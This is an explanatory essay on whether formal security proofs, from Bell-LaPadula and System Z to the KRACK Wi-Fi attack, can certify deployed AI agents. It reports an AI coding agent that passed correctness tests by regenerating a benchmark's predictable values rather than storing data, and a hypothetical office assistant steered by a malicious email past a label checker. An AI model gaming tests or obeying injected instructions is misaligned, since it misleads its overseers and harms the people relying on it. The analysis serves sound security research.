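# Whether formal security models can certify the safety of deployed AI systems

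## What a formal security model proves and what certification needs

A formal security model is a mathematical description of a computer system and its rules, with an exact definition of what makes the system secure. Computer scientists began writing these models around 1970, mostly for the US military, which wanted single machines to hold classified files while also serving people who lacked the clearance to read them. With an exact description, a mathematician can prove that no sequence of permitted steps, even one no tester would think to try, leads from a secure state to an insecure one. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) provided the basis for the best-known theorem of this kind. In 2025 and 2026, researchers proved security theorems about AI agents, which are programs in which a language model reads documents, uses software tools and acts for a user.

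Security researchers have argued since the 1980s about how much such a theorem shows about a machine in actual use. They disagree partly because they use the same words to mean different things.

### The vocabulary

A *policy* is the rule that separates permitted accesses, flows and actions from forbidden ones. A *formal model* describes the policy and the system it applies to in mathematics. The *Glossary* of the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's 1980s criteria for evaluating trusted computer systems, requires a formal model to contain the system's initial state, how it moves from one state to the next, and a definition of a secure state. The developers must prove that if the initial state is secure and all the model's assumptions hold, every later state will be secure. Much of the trouble with certification comes from those assumptions, which are easy to overlook.

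An *AI model*, as distinct from a formal model, is the trained network, such as a language model, inside an agent. The *implementation* is the code and configuration that engineers build from a design. The *deployed system* includes the AI model, the software around it, the hardware, the settings, the users and the surroundings, as they run in practice. An administrator's configuration mistake changes the deployed system but not the formal model.

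*Assurance* is justified confidence that the deployed system will behave acceptably. The US standards institute NIST defines it more generally, as grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved, and notes that assurance is usually relative to specific claims. An engineer can therefore have strong assurance for a narrow claim about a product and almost none for a broad one.

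*Certification* has two common senses. In the Orange Book, it is the technical evaluation of how far a system's design and implementation meet a set of security requirements. This evaluation supports a separate decision, accreditation, in which an official considers physical, personnel and administrative security as well as the software, then authorizes the system to process sensitive information in its actual surroundings. The National Academies' *Appendix F Glossary* uses "certification" for the administrative act of approving a system for a particular application. People who ask whether a theorem can certify an AI product usually mean approval, since that is what others rely on.

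*Security*, in the sense relevant to a formal security model, means that no forbidden access or flow occurs. *Safety* means that no unacceptable harm occurs. Either can fail without the other. If a program sends a supplier an old canteen menu that somebody stamped "confidential", security has failed and nobody is worse off. If a program keeps every secret and pays the month's wages into the wrong account, security has held and people can't pay their rent. (Verification researchers also speak of "safety properties", as Barthe (2026) does in *Formalization of Security*. That is a technical term for requirements that something bad never happens while a program runs, and the "something bad" may have no connection with injury or loss.)

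### Five premises

To get from a theorem to a safe deployed system, one needs an argument of roughly this shape:

1. The formal definition captures what people want.
2. The design provably meets that definition.
3. The running code and hardware match the design.
4. The environment matches the assumptions of the proof.
5. The property covers the harms that matter.

Therefore the deployed system is safe.

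The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts all five premises must accept the conclusion. A theorem about a design establishes the second premise. The argument cannot justify more confidence in the conclusion than in the least certain premise. If an operator is 99.9% sure of a machine-checked proof and 70% sure that the environment meets the proof's assumptions (both numbers are invented), the argument supports at most 70% confidence in the conclusion. Improving the proof would not raise that limit, because it comes from uncertainty about the environment.

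Recent work on software written by AI agents makes a similar distinction. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, distinguish a *requirement gap*, between what people want and what the written requirements contain, from a *model gap*, between the environment assumed in verification and the real one. A sound proof, they argue, can establish that a program meets its requirements in every situation the assumed environment allows, provided that the proof-checking software and the rest of the trusted computing base (the parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold) are correct. Such a proof does not close either gap. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) lists four gaps between intent and production, and on its account verification against a specification can close only one, the gap between the specification and the program.

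Krentsel and colleagues illustrate both gaps with an agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. The agent raised throughput sixfold and passed every correctness test by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values on demand instead of storing them. There was a requirement gap because nobody had written down that a store must keep what its clients put into it, and a model gap because real clients do not supply predictable values. This matters for certification because an agent searching for whatever will pass is likely to find an omission in the specification that benefits it, even one a human programmer might never notice.

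More mathematics can sometimes settle the first premise. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) says that if the original requirement is already formal, as with a machine-readable data schema, engineers may be able to prove that a specification is equivalent to it. If the requirement is a regulation or a design intention in ordinary language, such a proof is generally not available, and an authorized person has to judge whether to accept the specification. Security policies for offices nearly always begin in ordinary language.

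Premises 1 and 5 both fall under the requirement gap in Krentsel and colleagues' scheme and could be merged. Keeping them separate is useful in practice because a security team may write down exactly the secrecy rule it wanted, fully satisfying premise 1, without considering fraud, defamation or deleted records.

### A sound proof and a broken network

The history of Wi-Fi encryption shows how much a valid proof can leave unproved. Under the WPA2 standard, a phone or laptop and a Wi-Fi access point agree on a fresh encryption key by exchanging four messages, the "four-way handshake". In 2005, He, Sundararajan, Datta, Derek and Mitchell proved that, under various assumptions, the handshake yields a strong secret key even when an attacker alters and replays messages. The blog post *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) describes that proof as important and apparently correct. Other researchers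 had proved that the encryption modes are highly secure provided that nonces, numbers meant to be used only once with a given key, never repeat.

Vanhoef and Piessens (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, still broke the protocol. A device installs its new key when it receives the third message of the handshake. Radio links lose messages, so the access point resends the third message if it gets no proper reply. A device that receives it again reinstalls the same key and resets the nonce counter to its starting value. An attacker can collect and replay these retransmissions to force nonces to repeat, and can then use the repetition to decrypt traffic.

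The attack leaves premise 2 standing. Vanhoef and Piessens point out that they violated none of the properties in the formal analysis of the handshake: the session key stays private throughout. Every other premise gave way somewhere:

- **The definition** (premise 1) required a private key and confirmed identities. It contained no condition that a device install a key only once.
- **The code** (premise 3) was worse than the standard in one widespread case. Versions 2.4 and 2.5 of wpa_supplicant, a Wi-Fi client common on Linux, erased the key from memory after first use, apparently because of a remark in the standard, and then installed a key consisting entirely of zeros. Vanhoef and Piessens estimated that 31.2% of Android devices had this flaw.
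- **The environment** (premise 4) included lost and repeated messages, and the proofs did not model retransmission, according to Vanhoef's slides for *Key Reinstallation Attacks*. The encryption proof also depended on a condition, unrepeated nonces, that the handshake did not guarantee. Each half had a proof and the combination had none.
- **The harms** (premise 5) were stolen passwords and card numbers, and on some configurations forged traffic. A private key was only ever a means of preventing those.

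The 2005 proof was still worthwhile. Earlier attacks on protected Wi-Fi had not exploited flaws in this part of the standard, and Vanhoef and Piessens had to find an attack that the theorem did not rule out. Vendors could also fix the fault with patches that stopped a device from reinstalling a key. But a buyer in 2016 who took the handshake's proof to mean that nobody nearby could read their traffic would have been wrong, and nothing in the proof would have revealed the mistake.

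### The office assistant

The same premises apply to a simple AI agent. An office assistant built on a language model reads a user's confidential files and incoming email, and can send email. Its policy is that no confidential content may reach an outside address.

Good (1986), in *The Foundations of Computer Security*, happens to use a mail filter to explain what a proof about a program involves. His requirement is a relation R(x, y) between an input x and an output y: if the message's label is no higher than "secret", the output must be to mail it, and otherwise to sound an alarm. From the program S one derives a formula F(S, x, y) that describes what S does when it runs. The proof consists in showing that

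F(S, x, y) → R(x, y), for all x and y.

In words, the program does only what the requirement permits. Good compares the result to exhaustive testing against that one requirement. For the office assistant, x is a draft email with a label and a recipient, and R permits sending if the label is "public" or the recipient is inside the organization. Otherwise, the software must block the message.

Formal security models are useful for AI because the proof doesn't have to cover the language model, and nobody knows how to prove much about the behaviour of a large trained network directly. If a small checking program sits between the language model and the mail server, engineers can prove the checker correct without restricting what the language model writes, even when a malicious incoming email has manipulated its output.

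Suppose the engineers have such a proof and it is correct. Premise 1 fails if the assistant summarizes a confidential merger plan in new words and the labelling software marks the summary "public". The checker then lets the summary out, and R still holds because R concerns labels, whereas the user cared about content. Premise 3 fails if the company ships a version of the mail program that skips the checker for calendar invitations. Premise 4 fails if an inside address forwards everything to a private account elsewhere. Premise 5 fails if the assistant leaks nothing but sends a colleague a forged payment instruction, which costs the company money without breaking any rule about confidential content.

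An incident at Microsoft in early 2026 is close to this example, though no proof was involved. Customers had set a policy to stop Copilot Chat, Microsoft's workplace assistant, from processing email and files with certain sensitivity labels. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) reports that customers first complained on 21 January that confidential material was appearing in responses, and that Microsoft's advisory of 3 February blamed a "code issue" that let the assistant pick up labelled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The policy was adequate, but the code did not enforce it. DIGIT quoted Microsoft as saying that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorized to see. That may well be true, and nothing went wrong if "secure" means only that no person reads a file without permission, but the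 product still failed to keep the assistant out of labelled files, as customers had specified. A proof that it met the first definition of security would not have shown that it met the second.

### How much weight a proof can bear

*A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981) makes the classical case for proof as certification. Designers have to convince other people that a system is secure. Landwehr argued that they can do this by constructing a formal model, demonstrating that any system which enforces it is secure under the applicable regulations or company policy, and then demonstrating that the design behind the implementation enforces the model. The plan is sensible, but it requires more than a theorem. The middle step is premise 1, and comparing mathematics with a Defense Department regulation is work for lawyers and security officers as much as logicians. Landwehr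 also acknowledged the limits of the result. He wrote that "Each model defines its own world", and the formal models in his survey did not cover user authentication or denial of service.

Good granted that a proof about a formal model can be informative, but he would not draw far-reaching conclusions about the real system from it, because nobody knows whether the model is close enough to the real thing. He proposed proving the running system itself, which his group had done for two small systems. Proving the code leaves less to assume under premise 3, but the formula F comes from the rules of the programming language, so the compiler and the chip still have to follow those rules. It does little to support premise 1. Good acknowledged that theorems about a definition give some confidence that it is the intended one, but that this check is not foolproof.

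Most current practice treats a proof as one piece of evidence. In *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security* (1988), Bell defended his formal model as an abstraction for studying a problem of interest. Barthe describes a project that built a machine-checked formal model of the JavaCard virtual machine, a platform for programs on smart cards, and used it in a certification at EAL7. This is the highest assurance level of the Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The resulting certificate is conditional. Under Common Criteria (2022), a correct product counters the listed threats in combination with a correct operational environment, but evaluators examine only the product and accept the assumptions about the environment without testing them. The standard's examples include the assumptions that users will not write down their passwords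 and that nobody will connect the product to an untrusted network. An AI assistant that reads email from the internet would breach the second assumption in normal use. The buyer has to check the assumptions by other means and assemble the results into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

The harshest view is that a proof can do harm once people forget its conditions. Good feared in 1986 that users would put far too much trust in systems "just because they have a certification stamp". He compared these users to passengers on the Titanic, a ship that could have been useful within its limits. He was thinking of System Z, which John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory had just described. System Z satisfies Bell and LaPadula's definition of security while giving everyone access to everything. McLean had already argued, in *A Comment on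 the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, that one can prove their theorem for security models that are obviously not secure.

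## The Bell-LaPadula model and its Basic Security Theorem

In late 1972 three Air Force officers, Schell, Downey and Popek, were writing internal working notes on computer security. They counted Bell and LaPadula's project at the MITRE Corporation, a contractor in Massachusetts, among the efforts their ideas had influenced. Bell and LaPadula knew of no existing system that met their standard for a machine shared by people with different clearances.

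### The malicious program

One rule protects paper files fairly well: a person may read a document if their clearance is at least as high as its classification. A cleared officer could still copy a secret report onto plain paper and hand it to a stranger, but the military has vetted the officer and accepts that risk.

On a computer, programs do the reading and copying. Suppose an officer with a Secret clearance opens a war plan in a text editor that somebody else wrote. The editor displays the plan but also copies it into a file that anyone may read. Such a program is called a Trojan horse. The officer was allowed to read the plan and to write in the public file, so a system that applied only the paper rule would allow both requests.

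*Automated Proof of Bell-LaPadula Security Properties* (Cristiá and Rossi, 2020) explains why the designers needed a second rule. An operating system can decide whether a program may open a file, but it can't follow what the program then does with the data in the program's own memory. It can only restrict which files a program may have open together. Bell and LaPadula openly accepted this limit. *The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986) quotes their remark that they expected to protect "information containers" rather than the information itself. The office assistant that mislabelled a summary of the merger plan failed for the same reason, since its checker also looked only at the summary's label.

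### States, requests and decisions

Bell and LaPadula published several versions of their model. The definitions below follow McLean's restatement of the 1976 version, with words in place of some of his symbols.

A *security level* combines a classification, such as Secret, with a set of need-to-know categories, such as NATO or Nuclear. One level *dominates* another (written ≥) if its classification is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. In some pairs, neither level dominates the other. *A Discussion Of Formal Models* (Knowles, 1985) gives the example of Top Secret with the category NATO, and Secret with the categories NATO and Nuclear. A person cleared for the first therefore may not read a file marked with the second.

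A *subject* is a user or a program, and an *object* is a file. A *state* of the system has four parts, (b, M, f, H):

- **b**, the current accesses, is a set of triples (s, o, x). Each means that subject s now has object o open in mode x.
- **M**, the permission matrix, lists for each subject and object the modes in which that subject may open that object.
- **f** consists of three functions that assign levels: clearance(s), classification(o) and current(s). The last is the level at which the subject is working at the moment, and the clearance must dominate it.
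- **H** arranges the objects in a tree, like folders and files.

Of the four access modes, *read* lets a subject observe an object, *append* lets it alter the object without observing it, *write* allows both, and *execute* allows neither. Bell and LaPadula conceded in a footnote that *execute* does not work this way on real hardware, because running a program reveals something about its contents. The tree H comes from Multics, the operating system they had in mind. A subject with write access to a folder controls the permissions on the objects directly inside it. H appears in none of the three security properties, and McLean omits it.

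The state records who has which file open but not what the files contain, and a reader has to assume that the hardware limits programs to the recorded access. Rushby calls this the Object Monitor Assumption and points out that Bell and LaPadula never stated it. He states it as three constraints. A program's output may depend only on objects it has the right to observe. The program may change only objects it has the right to alter. The new values it gives those objects may also depend only on objects it has the right to observe.

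A subject makes a *request*, for example to open a file, and the system returns a *decision* of yes, no or error. R is the set of requests, D the set of decisions and V the set of states. The relation W ⊂ R × D × V × V contains the permitted steps, each made up of a request, the decision, the new state and the old state. The system Σ(R, D, W, z₀) is the set of all runs that start at the initial state z₀ and use only steps in W. McLean calls each step in such a run an *action*.

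### The three properties and the trusted subjects

A state is secure if it has all three of these properties:

1. **Simple security property.** For every (s, o, x) in b where x is read or write, clearance(s) ≥ classification(o). This is the paper rule.
2. **Star property.** For every (s, o, x) in b where s is an untrusted subject: if x is read, current(s) ≥ classification(o); if x is append, classification(o) ≥ current(s); if x is write, the two levels are equal.
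3. **Discretionary security property.** For every (s, o, x) in b, the matrix M lists x among the modes permitted to s for o.

A system is secure if every state in every one of its runs is secure.

The star property is meant to guard against Trojan horses. It requires that if an untrusted program s has object p open for reading and object q open for appending, then classification(q) ≥ current(s) ≥ classification(p), where current(s) is the program's current security level. The program can therefore copy information only to the same level or a higher one. An untrusted text editor, for example, could not have a Secret plan open for reading and a public file open for appending at the same time.

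Some legitimate programs have to break this rule. A program that strips the secret paragraphs from a report and releases the rest must read high and write low. Bell recalls that *trusted subjects* resulted from difficulties that a prototype of a secure Unix operating system had with the original star property. These subjects are exempt from the star property but still bound by the other two properties. The third volume of the original reports, which Bell wrote alone, allows an exemption only after a demonstration that the subject will not leak information in the way the star property is meant to prevent. The theorem does not cover that demonstration. It takes the list of trusted subjects as given, so its proof remains correct even if a careless administrator puts the Trojan horse on the list.

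The versions of the model differ enough to cause confusion. In the first 1973 report, a secure state required only that clearances and need-to-know categories cover the files in use. That version had no star property, and Bell and LaPadula noted that the result held whatever the permission matrix contained. An early form of the star property compared each newly requested object with every object the subject already had open. The third volume added the tree of objects and the current level, which reduced this to a single comparison. By 1976 the discretionary property had become part of the definition of security. In 1988 Bell used a version with two working levels per subject, a maximum for viewing and a minimum for altering. Knowles found that the rules for granting permissions differ between passages even within the 1976 report.

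### The theorem and its proof

Consider an action that takes the system from (b, M, f, H) to (b′, M′, f′, H′). For each of the three properties, the theorem uses two conditions:

- (i) every access that is in b′ and was not in b satisfies the property under the new levels f′ and permissions M′;
- (ii) every access in b that would violate the property under f′ and M′ is absent from b′.

**Basic Security Theorem.** The system Σ(R, D, W, z₀) is secure if and only if z₀ is a secure state and every action meets conditions (i) and (ii) for all three properties.

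In the original, Theorems A1, A2 and A3 give the conditions for the simple security, star and discretionary properties, and the Basic Security Theorem follows from them as a corollary.

The proof from right to left is by induction on the number of steps. The initial state z₀ is secure by assumption. Suppose that the state after n − 1 steps is secure, and take any access in the state after n steps. If the access is new, it satisfies the three properties by condition (i). If the system carried it over from the previous state, it also satisfies them, because condition (ii) requires the system to remove any access that no longer does. So the state after n steps is secure. By induction, every state in every run is secure, and so the system is secure.

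Conversely, if the system is secure, its first state is secure and every action satisfies (i) and (ii). If an action broke either condition, the next state would contain an access that violates one of the properties, so the system would not be secure.

The inductive step never uses the assumption that the previous state was secure, because conditions (i) and (ii) together require the new state to be secure whatever the previous state was. This explains an error that McLean found in the 1976 text. The text's definition of a secure system placed no requirement on the initial state z₀, so a system could start in an insecure state, move to a secure one, stay secure and still count as secure, contrary to the "only if" half of the theorem. Bell agreed that the error was "real but not devastating" and fixed it by assuming a secure initial state from the outset.

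The first 1973 theorem relied more on induction. Levels never changed, and the system checked only new accesses. An old access remained acceptable because it had been acceptable before, by the induction hypothesis, and nothing relevant had changed. Bell and LaPadula then proved a second version in which clearances may rise and classifications may fall. If clearance(s) ≥ classification(o) held before such a change, it still holds afterwards, since the larger side has grown or the smaller side has shrunk. Under this version, a system may relabel a Secret file as Unclassified and still meet the definition of secure. A step of this kind is central to System Z.

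According to Rushby, Bell and LaPadula made no further use of the theorem in the form above. They relied on a more convenient corollary: if z₀ is secure and each rule always turns a secure state into a secure state, then the system is secure. This splits the proof into one small argument per rule. The 1976 report has eleven rules, modelled on Multics, for opening and releasing files, granting and withdrawing permissions, creating and deleting objects, and changing levels. The rule for releasing a file only removes a triple from b, so it cannot introduce a violation. The rule for opening a file to read it adds one triple, after the system has checked that triple against all three properties.

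Arguments this small are well suited to machine proof. Knowles rewrote the formal model in a specification language called VERUS and proved that each rule preserves security. Cristiá and Rossi went further with a version of the early reports that has two access modes, read and write. They used a solver to show that no operation leads from a state with the required property to a state without it. They believe theirs was the first fully automatic proof, nearly fifty years after the original. Automation raises confidence in the second premise of the certification argument, that the design meets the definition, but not in the first.

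### Why the authors wanted an inductive property

Two subjects, two objects and four modes allow 16 possible triples, and therefore 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different sets b. With ten subjects and a hundred files, the number is 2⁴⁰⁰⁰, and a tester could check only a tiny fraction of those states. If security is inductive, the tester needs to check only the first state and each kind of step.

Bell and LaPadula contrasted security with deadlock, in which programs wait for one another forever. Suppose two programs each need a tape drive and a printer. One takes the drive and the other takes the printer. Neither program is stuck yet, but if both need the two devices at once, neither can finish. A scheduler that checks only whether the next state is already deadlocked won't prevent this. For security, as Rushby quotes them, the "minimum check" that the next state is secure is both necessary and sufficient,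 so a system needn't look further ahead.

McLean replied that an analogous theorem also holds for deadlock. Even in Bell's view, though, induction shows how easily a system can maintain a property, not whether the property is desirable. Bell wrote in 1988 that being inductive is "not a justification", only a pleasant characteristic, and that undesirable properties can have it too.

### Alice and Bob

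In a small example, Alice has a Secret clearance and Bob an Unclassified one, and each is working at the level of their clearance. The system holds a Secret plan and an Unclassified memo. The matrix M permits both people to read and append to both files, though a clerk gave Bob permission to read the plan by mistake. Neither person is a trusted subject. At the start nobody has a file open, so b is empty. All three properties hold because there is no access to violate them.

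The system now receives four requests and applies the rules for opening files as Knowles sets them out.

| Request | Simple security | Star | Discretionary | Decision | b afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice: read the plan | passes | passes | passes | yes | (Alice, plan, read) |
| 2. Bob: read the plan | fails | fails | passes | no | unchanged |
| 3. Alice: append to the memo | passes | fails | passes | no | unchanged |
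| 4. Bob: append to the plan | passes | passes | passes | yes | (Alice, plan, read), (Bob, plan, append) |

After the first request, b contains one access. Alice's clearance and current level both equal the plan's classification, and M permits her to read it, so the new state has all three properties. Granting the second request would violate the simple security property, whatever the clerk wrote in M, so the system refuses it and the state does not change.

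The third request is the Trojan horse attack. The editor Alice is running has the plan open and asks to append to the memo. The simple security property allows this because appending reveals nothing to Alice, and M also permits it. Only the star property forbids it, because the memo's level, Unclassified, does not dominate Alice's current level, Secret. The system refuses the request, and the state is again unchanged and secure. The system would also refuse if Alice only wanted to add a lunch time to the memo, because it can't tell her honest request from the editor's dishonest one.

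The fourth request often surprises people because Bob may add to the war plan even though he may not read it. The model allows this because adding to the plan moves information upwards. The final state contains two accesses, and both satisfy all three properties. If M had not listed append for Bob, the discretionary property alone would have stopped him. Since M does list it, he can add nonsense to the plan. Knowles notes that Bell and LaPadula said their formal model does not address data integrity or *covert channels*, which are ways of signalling through system features not intended for communication.

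Rushby describes one such channel. Suppose there are eight Unclassified memos instead of one. Alice's editor reads eight bits of the plan and opens memo number k for reading whenever bit k is 1. The system allows this because a Secret-level program may read Unclassified files. The editor then closes the plan and requests that its current level be lowered to Unclassified. The system allows this too, because the only files still open are Unclassified. The editor then checks which memos it has open, recovers the eight bits, and writes them into a memo for Bob to read. Every rule preserves security and every state is secure, so the theorem applies throughout. Yet by repeating the cycle, the editor can copy out the whole plan, one character at a time.

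### What the formal model was for

In their first report, Bell and LaPadula limited their aim to certifying that no compromise would occur inside the computer, which they described as "only part of a total system". They warned that their theorem does not apply unless the system guarantees that nobody can bypass the rules in W, and they named certifying this as a central design problem. The foreword adds that the report's assumptions do not necessarily apply to any specific system.

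In 1988 Bell listed three things that such a formal model had to provide: descriptive capability, meaning that designers can express the situation they care about; general mechanisms for analysing secure systems as a class; and help with specific solutions, meaning the design and analysis of particular machines. The definitions of state and access serve the first aim, the theorem and its corollaries the second, and the eleven rules for Multics the third.

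He also explained why the model's definition of "security" was so narrow. Physicists can compare a theory with the motion of the planets, but computer security had no such clear external reality, so Bell and LaPadula chose a definition. Reviewers could then judge whether the definition was appropriate and separately check the mathematics for errors. Bell and LaPadula began with a few aspects of security and intended to add more.

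Anyone using the formal model then has to represent the real system faithfully, which for Bell means identifying every relevant transition and describing each one correctly. Analyzing a flawed description has little value, however good the mathematics. If the office assistant's engineers forget that calendar invitations bypass the checker, W will lack that step, and a proof about W cannot reveal the omission.

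In *Looking Back at the Bell-La Padula Model*, Bell (2005) similarly credits the formal model with producing "conceptual tools for the analysis and design of secure computer systems". He credits the model and the engineering projects of the time together with identifying security principles that had lasted. A designer can use such conceptual tools to find that a proposed rule would let the text editor copy the plan, and change the rule before anyone builds the machine.

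## System Z and the dispute over what the theorem shows

By 1983, some researchers were citing the Basic Security Theorem as evidence that Bell and LaPadula had defined security correctly. In 1985 McLean tested that argument. He reasoned that if the theorem supports their definition, nobody should be able to prove a matching theorem for a very different definition, especially one that obviously permits leaks.

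### The dagger property

Marv Schaefer, who had heard McLean's doubts, supplied an obviously bad definition and challenged him to prove the theorem for it. It replaces the star property with something close to its reverse, the *dagger property*:

For every (s, o, write) in b, current(s) ≥ classification(o).

Under the star property, a program working at the Secret level may open a file in write mode only if the file is also Secret. Under the dagger property, it may write to Secret files and to any file at a lower level, so Alice's text editor could copy the war plan into a public file or, in McLean's example, the *Washington Post*. McLean then called a state "secure" if it has the simple security property, the dagger property and the discretionary property.

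The old proof still works if conditions (i) and (ii) refer to the dagger property instead of the star property. A system that starts "secure" and meets both conditions at every step stays "secure", even while its users copy secrets into public files.

McLean pointed out that the same proof works for a rule that lets people read only files classified above their clearance. Rushby extended the point to any property of states that one can effectively check. Suppose we call a state "secure" when Bob, who has no clearance, has the war plan open for reading. If we open it for him at the start and refuse every request to close it, then by induction every state of the system is "secure". McLean concluded that the theorem expresses "a property of state indexing, not of security", since it requires only a numbered sequence of states.

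McLean thought that assessing a formal security model raises two real problems, which are deciding whether its definition captures what people mean by security and proving that a real system meets it. The theorem doesn't help with the first, because a version of it can be proved for good and bad definitions alike. He thought it barely helps with the second, because its conditions are so close to its conclusion. It says that if no forbidden access is added and none is allowed to remain, there is none. The hard work is showing that an actual system meets those conditions, and he suspected that people had confused that work with the theorem. Researchers had come to expect every new definition of security to include its own version of the proof. He considered this a waste of time and cited three papers as examples, two of which he had co-authored.

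McLean acknowledged that Bell and LaPadula had claimed only that security is inductive. He was criticizing how others used the result.

### A system that grants every request

The 1985 argument removes a reason for trusting Bell and LaPadula's definition, but it doesn't show that the definition is wrong. Showing that requires a standard independent of the definition, which McLean looked for in *Reasoning About Security Models* (1987). He borrowed his method from logic, where researchers characterize one concept in two separate ways and then prove that the two agree. The Basic Security Theorem doesn't provide two separate characterizations, although it resembles such a proof because it connects secure systems with the steps they take. Under the theorem, a step is acceptable exactly when it leads to a secure state, so any mistake in the definition of a secure state carries over to the steps.

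McLean therefore wrote a separate definition of a *secure action*. Its main idea is that a system may not change the rules and use the changed rules in the same step:

- An action that opens a file must be proper under the levels and permissions already in force, and must leave them unchanged.
- An action that changes a clearance, a classification or a current level must leave the other two kinds of level alone, along with all permissions and open files. No file already open may violate the new level.
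- An action that withdraws a permission somebody is using must also close that access.
- Only the owner of a file may change its permissions. (McLean added this condition because it seemed intuitively right. Bell and LaPadula's properties contain nothing like it.)

He proved that a system that starts in a secure state and performs only secure actions stays in secure states. The converse is false, and his counterexample is System Z. It starts in a secure state and has one type of action. Whenever a subject requests any kind of access to any object, the system lowers every subject and every object to the lowest security level, enters the permission in the matrix M, and adds the access to b.

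Alice (Secret clearance) and Bob (Unclassified) can now make the same four requests as before, from the same starting state.

| Request | Ordinary rules | System Z | Access that System Z adds to b | Is the new state "secure"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice: read the plan | yes | yes | (Alice, plan, read) | yes |
| 2. Bob: read the plan | no | yes | (Bob, plan, read) | yes |
| 3. Alice: append to the memo | no | yes | (Alice, memo, append) | yes |
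| 4. Bob: append to the plan | yes | yes | (Bob, plan, append) | yes |

The ordinary rules would also have granted the first request, but in answering it, System Z lowers Alice's clearance and the plan's classification to Unclassified. From then on every level in the system is the same, so every comparison of levels succeeds. When Bob opens the plan, his clearance and current level both equal its classification, which satisfies the simple security and star properties. M lists his permission, which satisfies the discretionary property. When Alice's editor copies the plan into the memo, both files are Unclassified. The plan's contents have not changed, and Bob can now read them in both files.

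McLean's definition excludes the very first action, because it changes levels and opens a file together. His case against Bell and LaPadula's definition has three premises:

1. Only secure systems meet an adequate definition of "secure system".
2. System Z meets Bell and LaPadula's definition.
3. System Z is not secure.

Therefore their definition is not adequate. McLean also concluded more broadly that no definition based solely on secure states can be adequate. He thought such a definition could at best identify acceptable starting points.

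He had first published the example in June 1986 in the *Computer Security Forum*, which its editor distributed over the Arpanet, and the replies continued until December. According to Good, critics dismissed System Z as "stupid" and "bizarre". Good answered that this did not defend the acceptance criteria, which were at fault for accepting such a system.

### Bell's reply

Bell replied in 1988. He first restated the example as the "Basic Z Rule", which differs slightly from McLean's. Under Bell's rule, a subject explicitly requests a regrade. The rule then lowers every object to the lowest level and permits every subject to use every object in every mode, but it opens no file. Subjects keep their clearances, but the rule lowers the minimum level at which they may alter files so that the star property won't stop them later. Bell's rule also includes a yes-or-no condition that lets designers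 limit who may use it and when. McLean's rule has no such limit and operates on every request.

Bell agreed that a system with this rule meets his definition. He disputed the other two premises.

Against the premise about adequacy, he distinguished *defined-security*, which consists of the three properties, from *intuitive-security*, which is whatever people have in mind when they use the word. The formal model promised only the first. To show that a mismatch between definitions proves nothing, he gave three definitions of a greatest common divisor d of two integers a and b:

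- **Definition A:** every common divisor of a and b divides d.
- **Definition B:** the same, and d divides both a and b.
- **Definition H:** the same as B, and d is positive.

For 4 and 6, definition H gives only 2, definition B gives 2 and −2, and definition A gives 2, −2 and 0. Bell argued that no two of these definitions are equivalent, but that this does not show any of them to be inadequate. In his view, McLean had likewise shown only that two definitions of security differ, and had then used his own intuition to choose between them.

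The analogy works for definitions B and H, since a mathematician can use either by keeping track of signs, but it works less well for definition A. The common divisors of 4 and 6 are 1, 2 and their negatives, and all of these divide 12, so 12 is a greatest common divisor of 4 and 6 by definition A. A pupil who used that definition to simplify 4/6 could end up dividing both numbers by 12, so a teacher would have a reason beyond personal taste to call it the wrong definition for that job.

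Bell himself describes the simple security property as the direct analogue of published military regulations on classified documents. Those regulations exist to keep people like Bob away from Secret war plans. McLean can therefore call System Z insecure based on the rule that Bell and LaPadula set out to express in their definition of security, without relying on a private intuition.

Bell's distinction does defend the formal model if defined-security covers only some aspects of security, because insecure systems may then meet the definition without discrediting it. Similarly, an eye test isn't defective because a reckless driver can pass it, provided that nobody treats it as a complete driving test. But this defence is a problem for anyone who wants a certificate. It means accepting that a proof of defined-security doesn't establish security in the ordinary sense, and McLean was attacking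 the inference from one to the other.

Bell disputed the premise that System Z is insecure by describing a computer carried by forward observers, soldiers who may be captured. Its specification requires a function that destroys all sensitive information in an emergency. The machine does this by overwriting every file, then regrades the empty files as Unclassified. Bell wrote that numerous accredited systems had such a function. The formal model leaves out the contents of files, so it shows only the regrading, which looks exactly like the Basic Z Rule.

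This is a good reason not to ban the rule outright, but it doesn't make System Z secure, because System Z regrades files without erasing them. If anything, the example supports McLean's argument. The soldiers' machine and a machine that simply relabels its secrets as public have the same description in the formal model, so any proof about that description applies equally to both. Bell also conceded that a design which used the rule at every step, as McLean's System Z does, would prompt some discussion, most likely followed by restrictions.

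### Tranquility and rule 11

Several people who replied to System Z thought that Bell and LaPadula had already excluded it through the principle of *tranquility*, under which security levels stay fixed. Bell distinguished *strong tranquility*, under which the levels of objects never change after the initial state, from *weak tranquility*, under which they change only when an authorized subject explicitly requests it.

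McLean answered that the 1976 report, the version everyone was using, doesn't mention tranquility, and that its eleventh rule for Multics violates it by changing an object's classification. He thought this was sensible, because a system in which no file could ever change its classification would be too restrictive to use. Rushby had also failed to find the term in the 1976 report, although some of the results there cite the condition without naming it. Bell located the principle in the first report of 1973 and said designers could add it if they disliked the Basic Z Rule. These accounts are compatible, because the principle was part of the early work but the 1976 definition does not require it.

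Rule 11 is worth a closer look because it contains a more realistic version of System Z. As Rushby sets it out, a subject that wants to change a file's classification must pass four checks:

1. The subject's current level dominates the file's present classification.
2. If the subject is untrusted, the new classification is no lower than the old one and no higher than the subject's current level.
3. Everyone who has the file open for reading is working at a level that dominates the new classification.
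4. The change does not cause a violation of the star property.

Rushby observed that Bell and LaPadula's definition of security requires only the third and fourth checks, even though the second is "utterly essential" to any real security. If a programmer leaves out the second check, Alice's malicious text editor, running at the Secret level, can ask to relabel the war plan as Unclassified. Her level equals the plan's, so the first check passes. Nobody is reading the plan from too low a level or writing in it, so the third and fourth pass too. The system then changes the label, which lets Bob open the plan.

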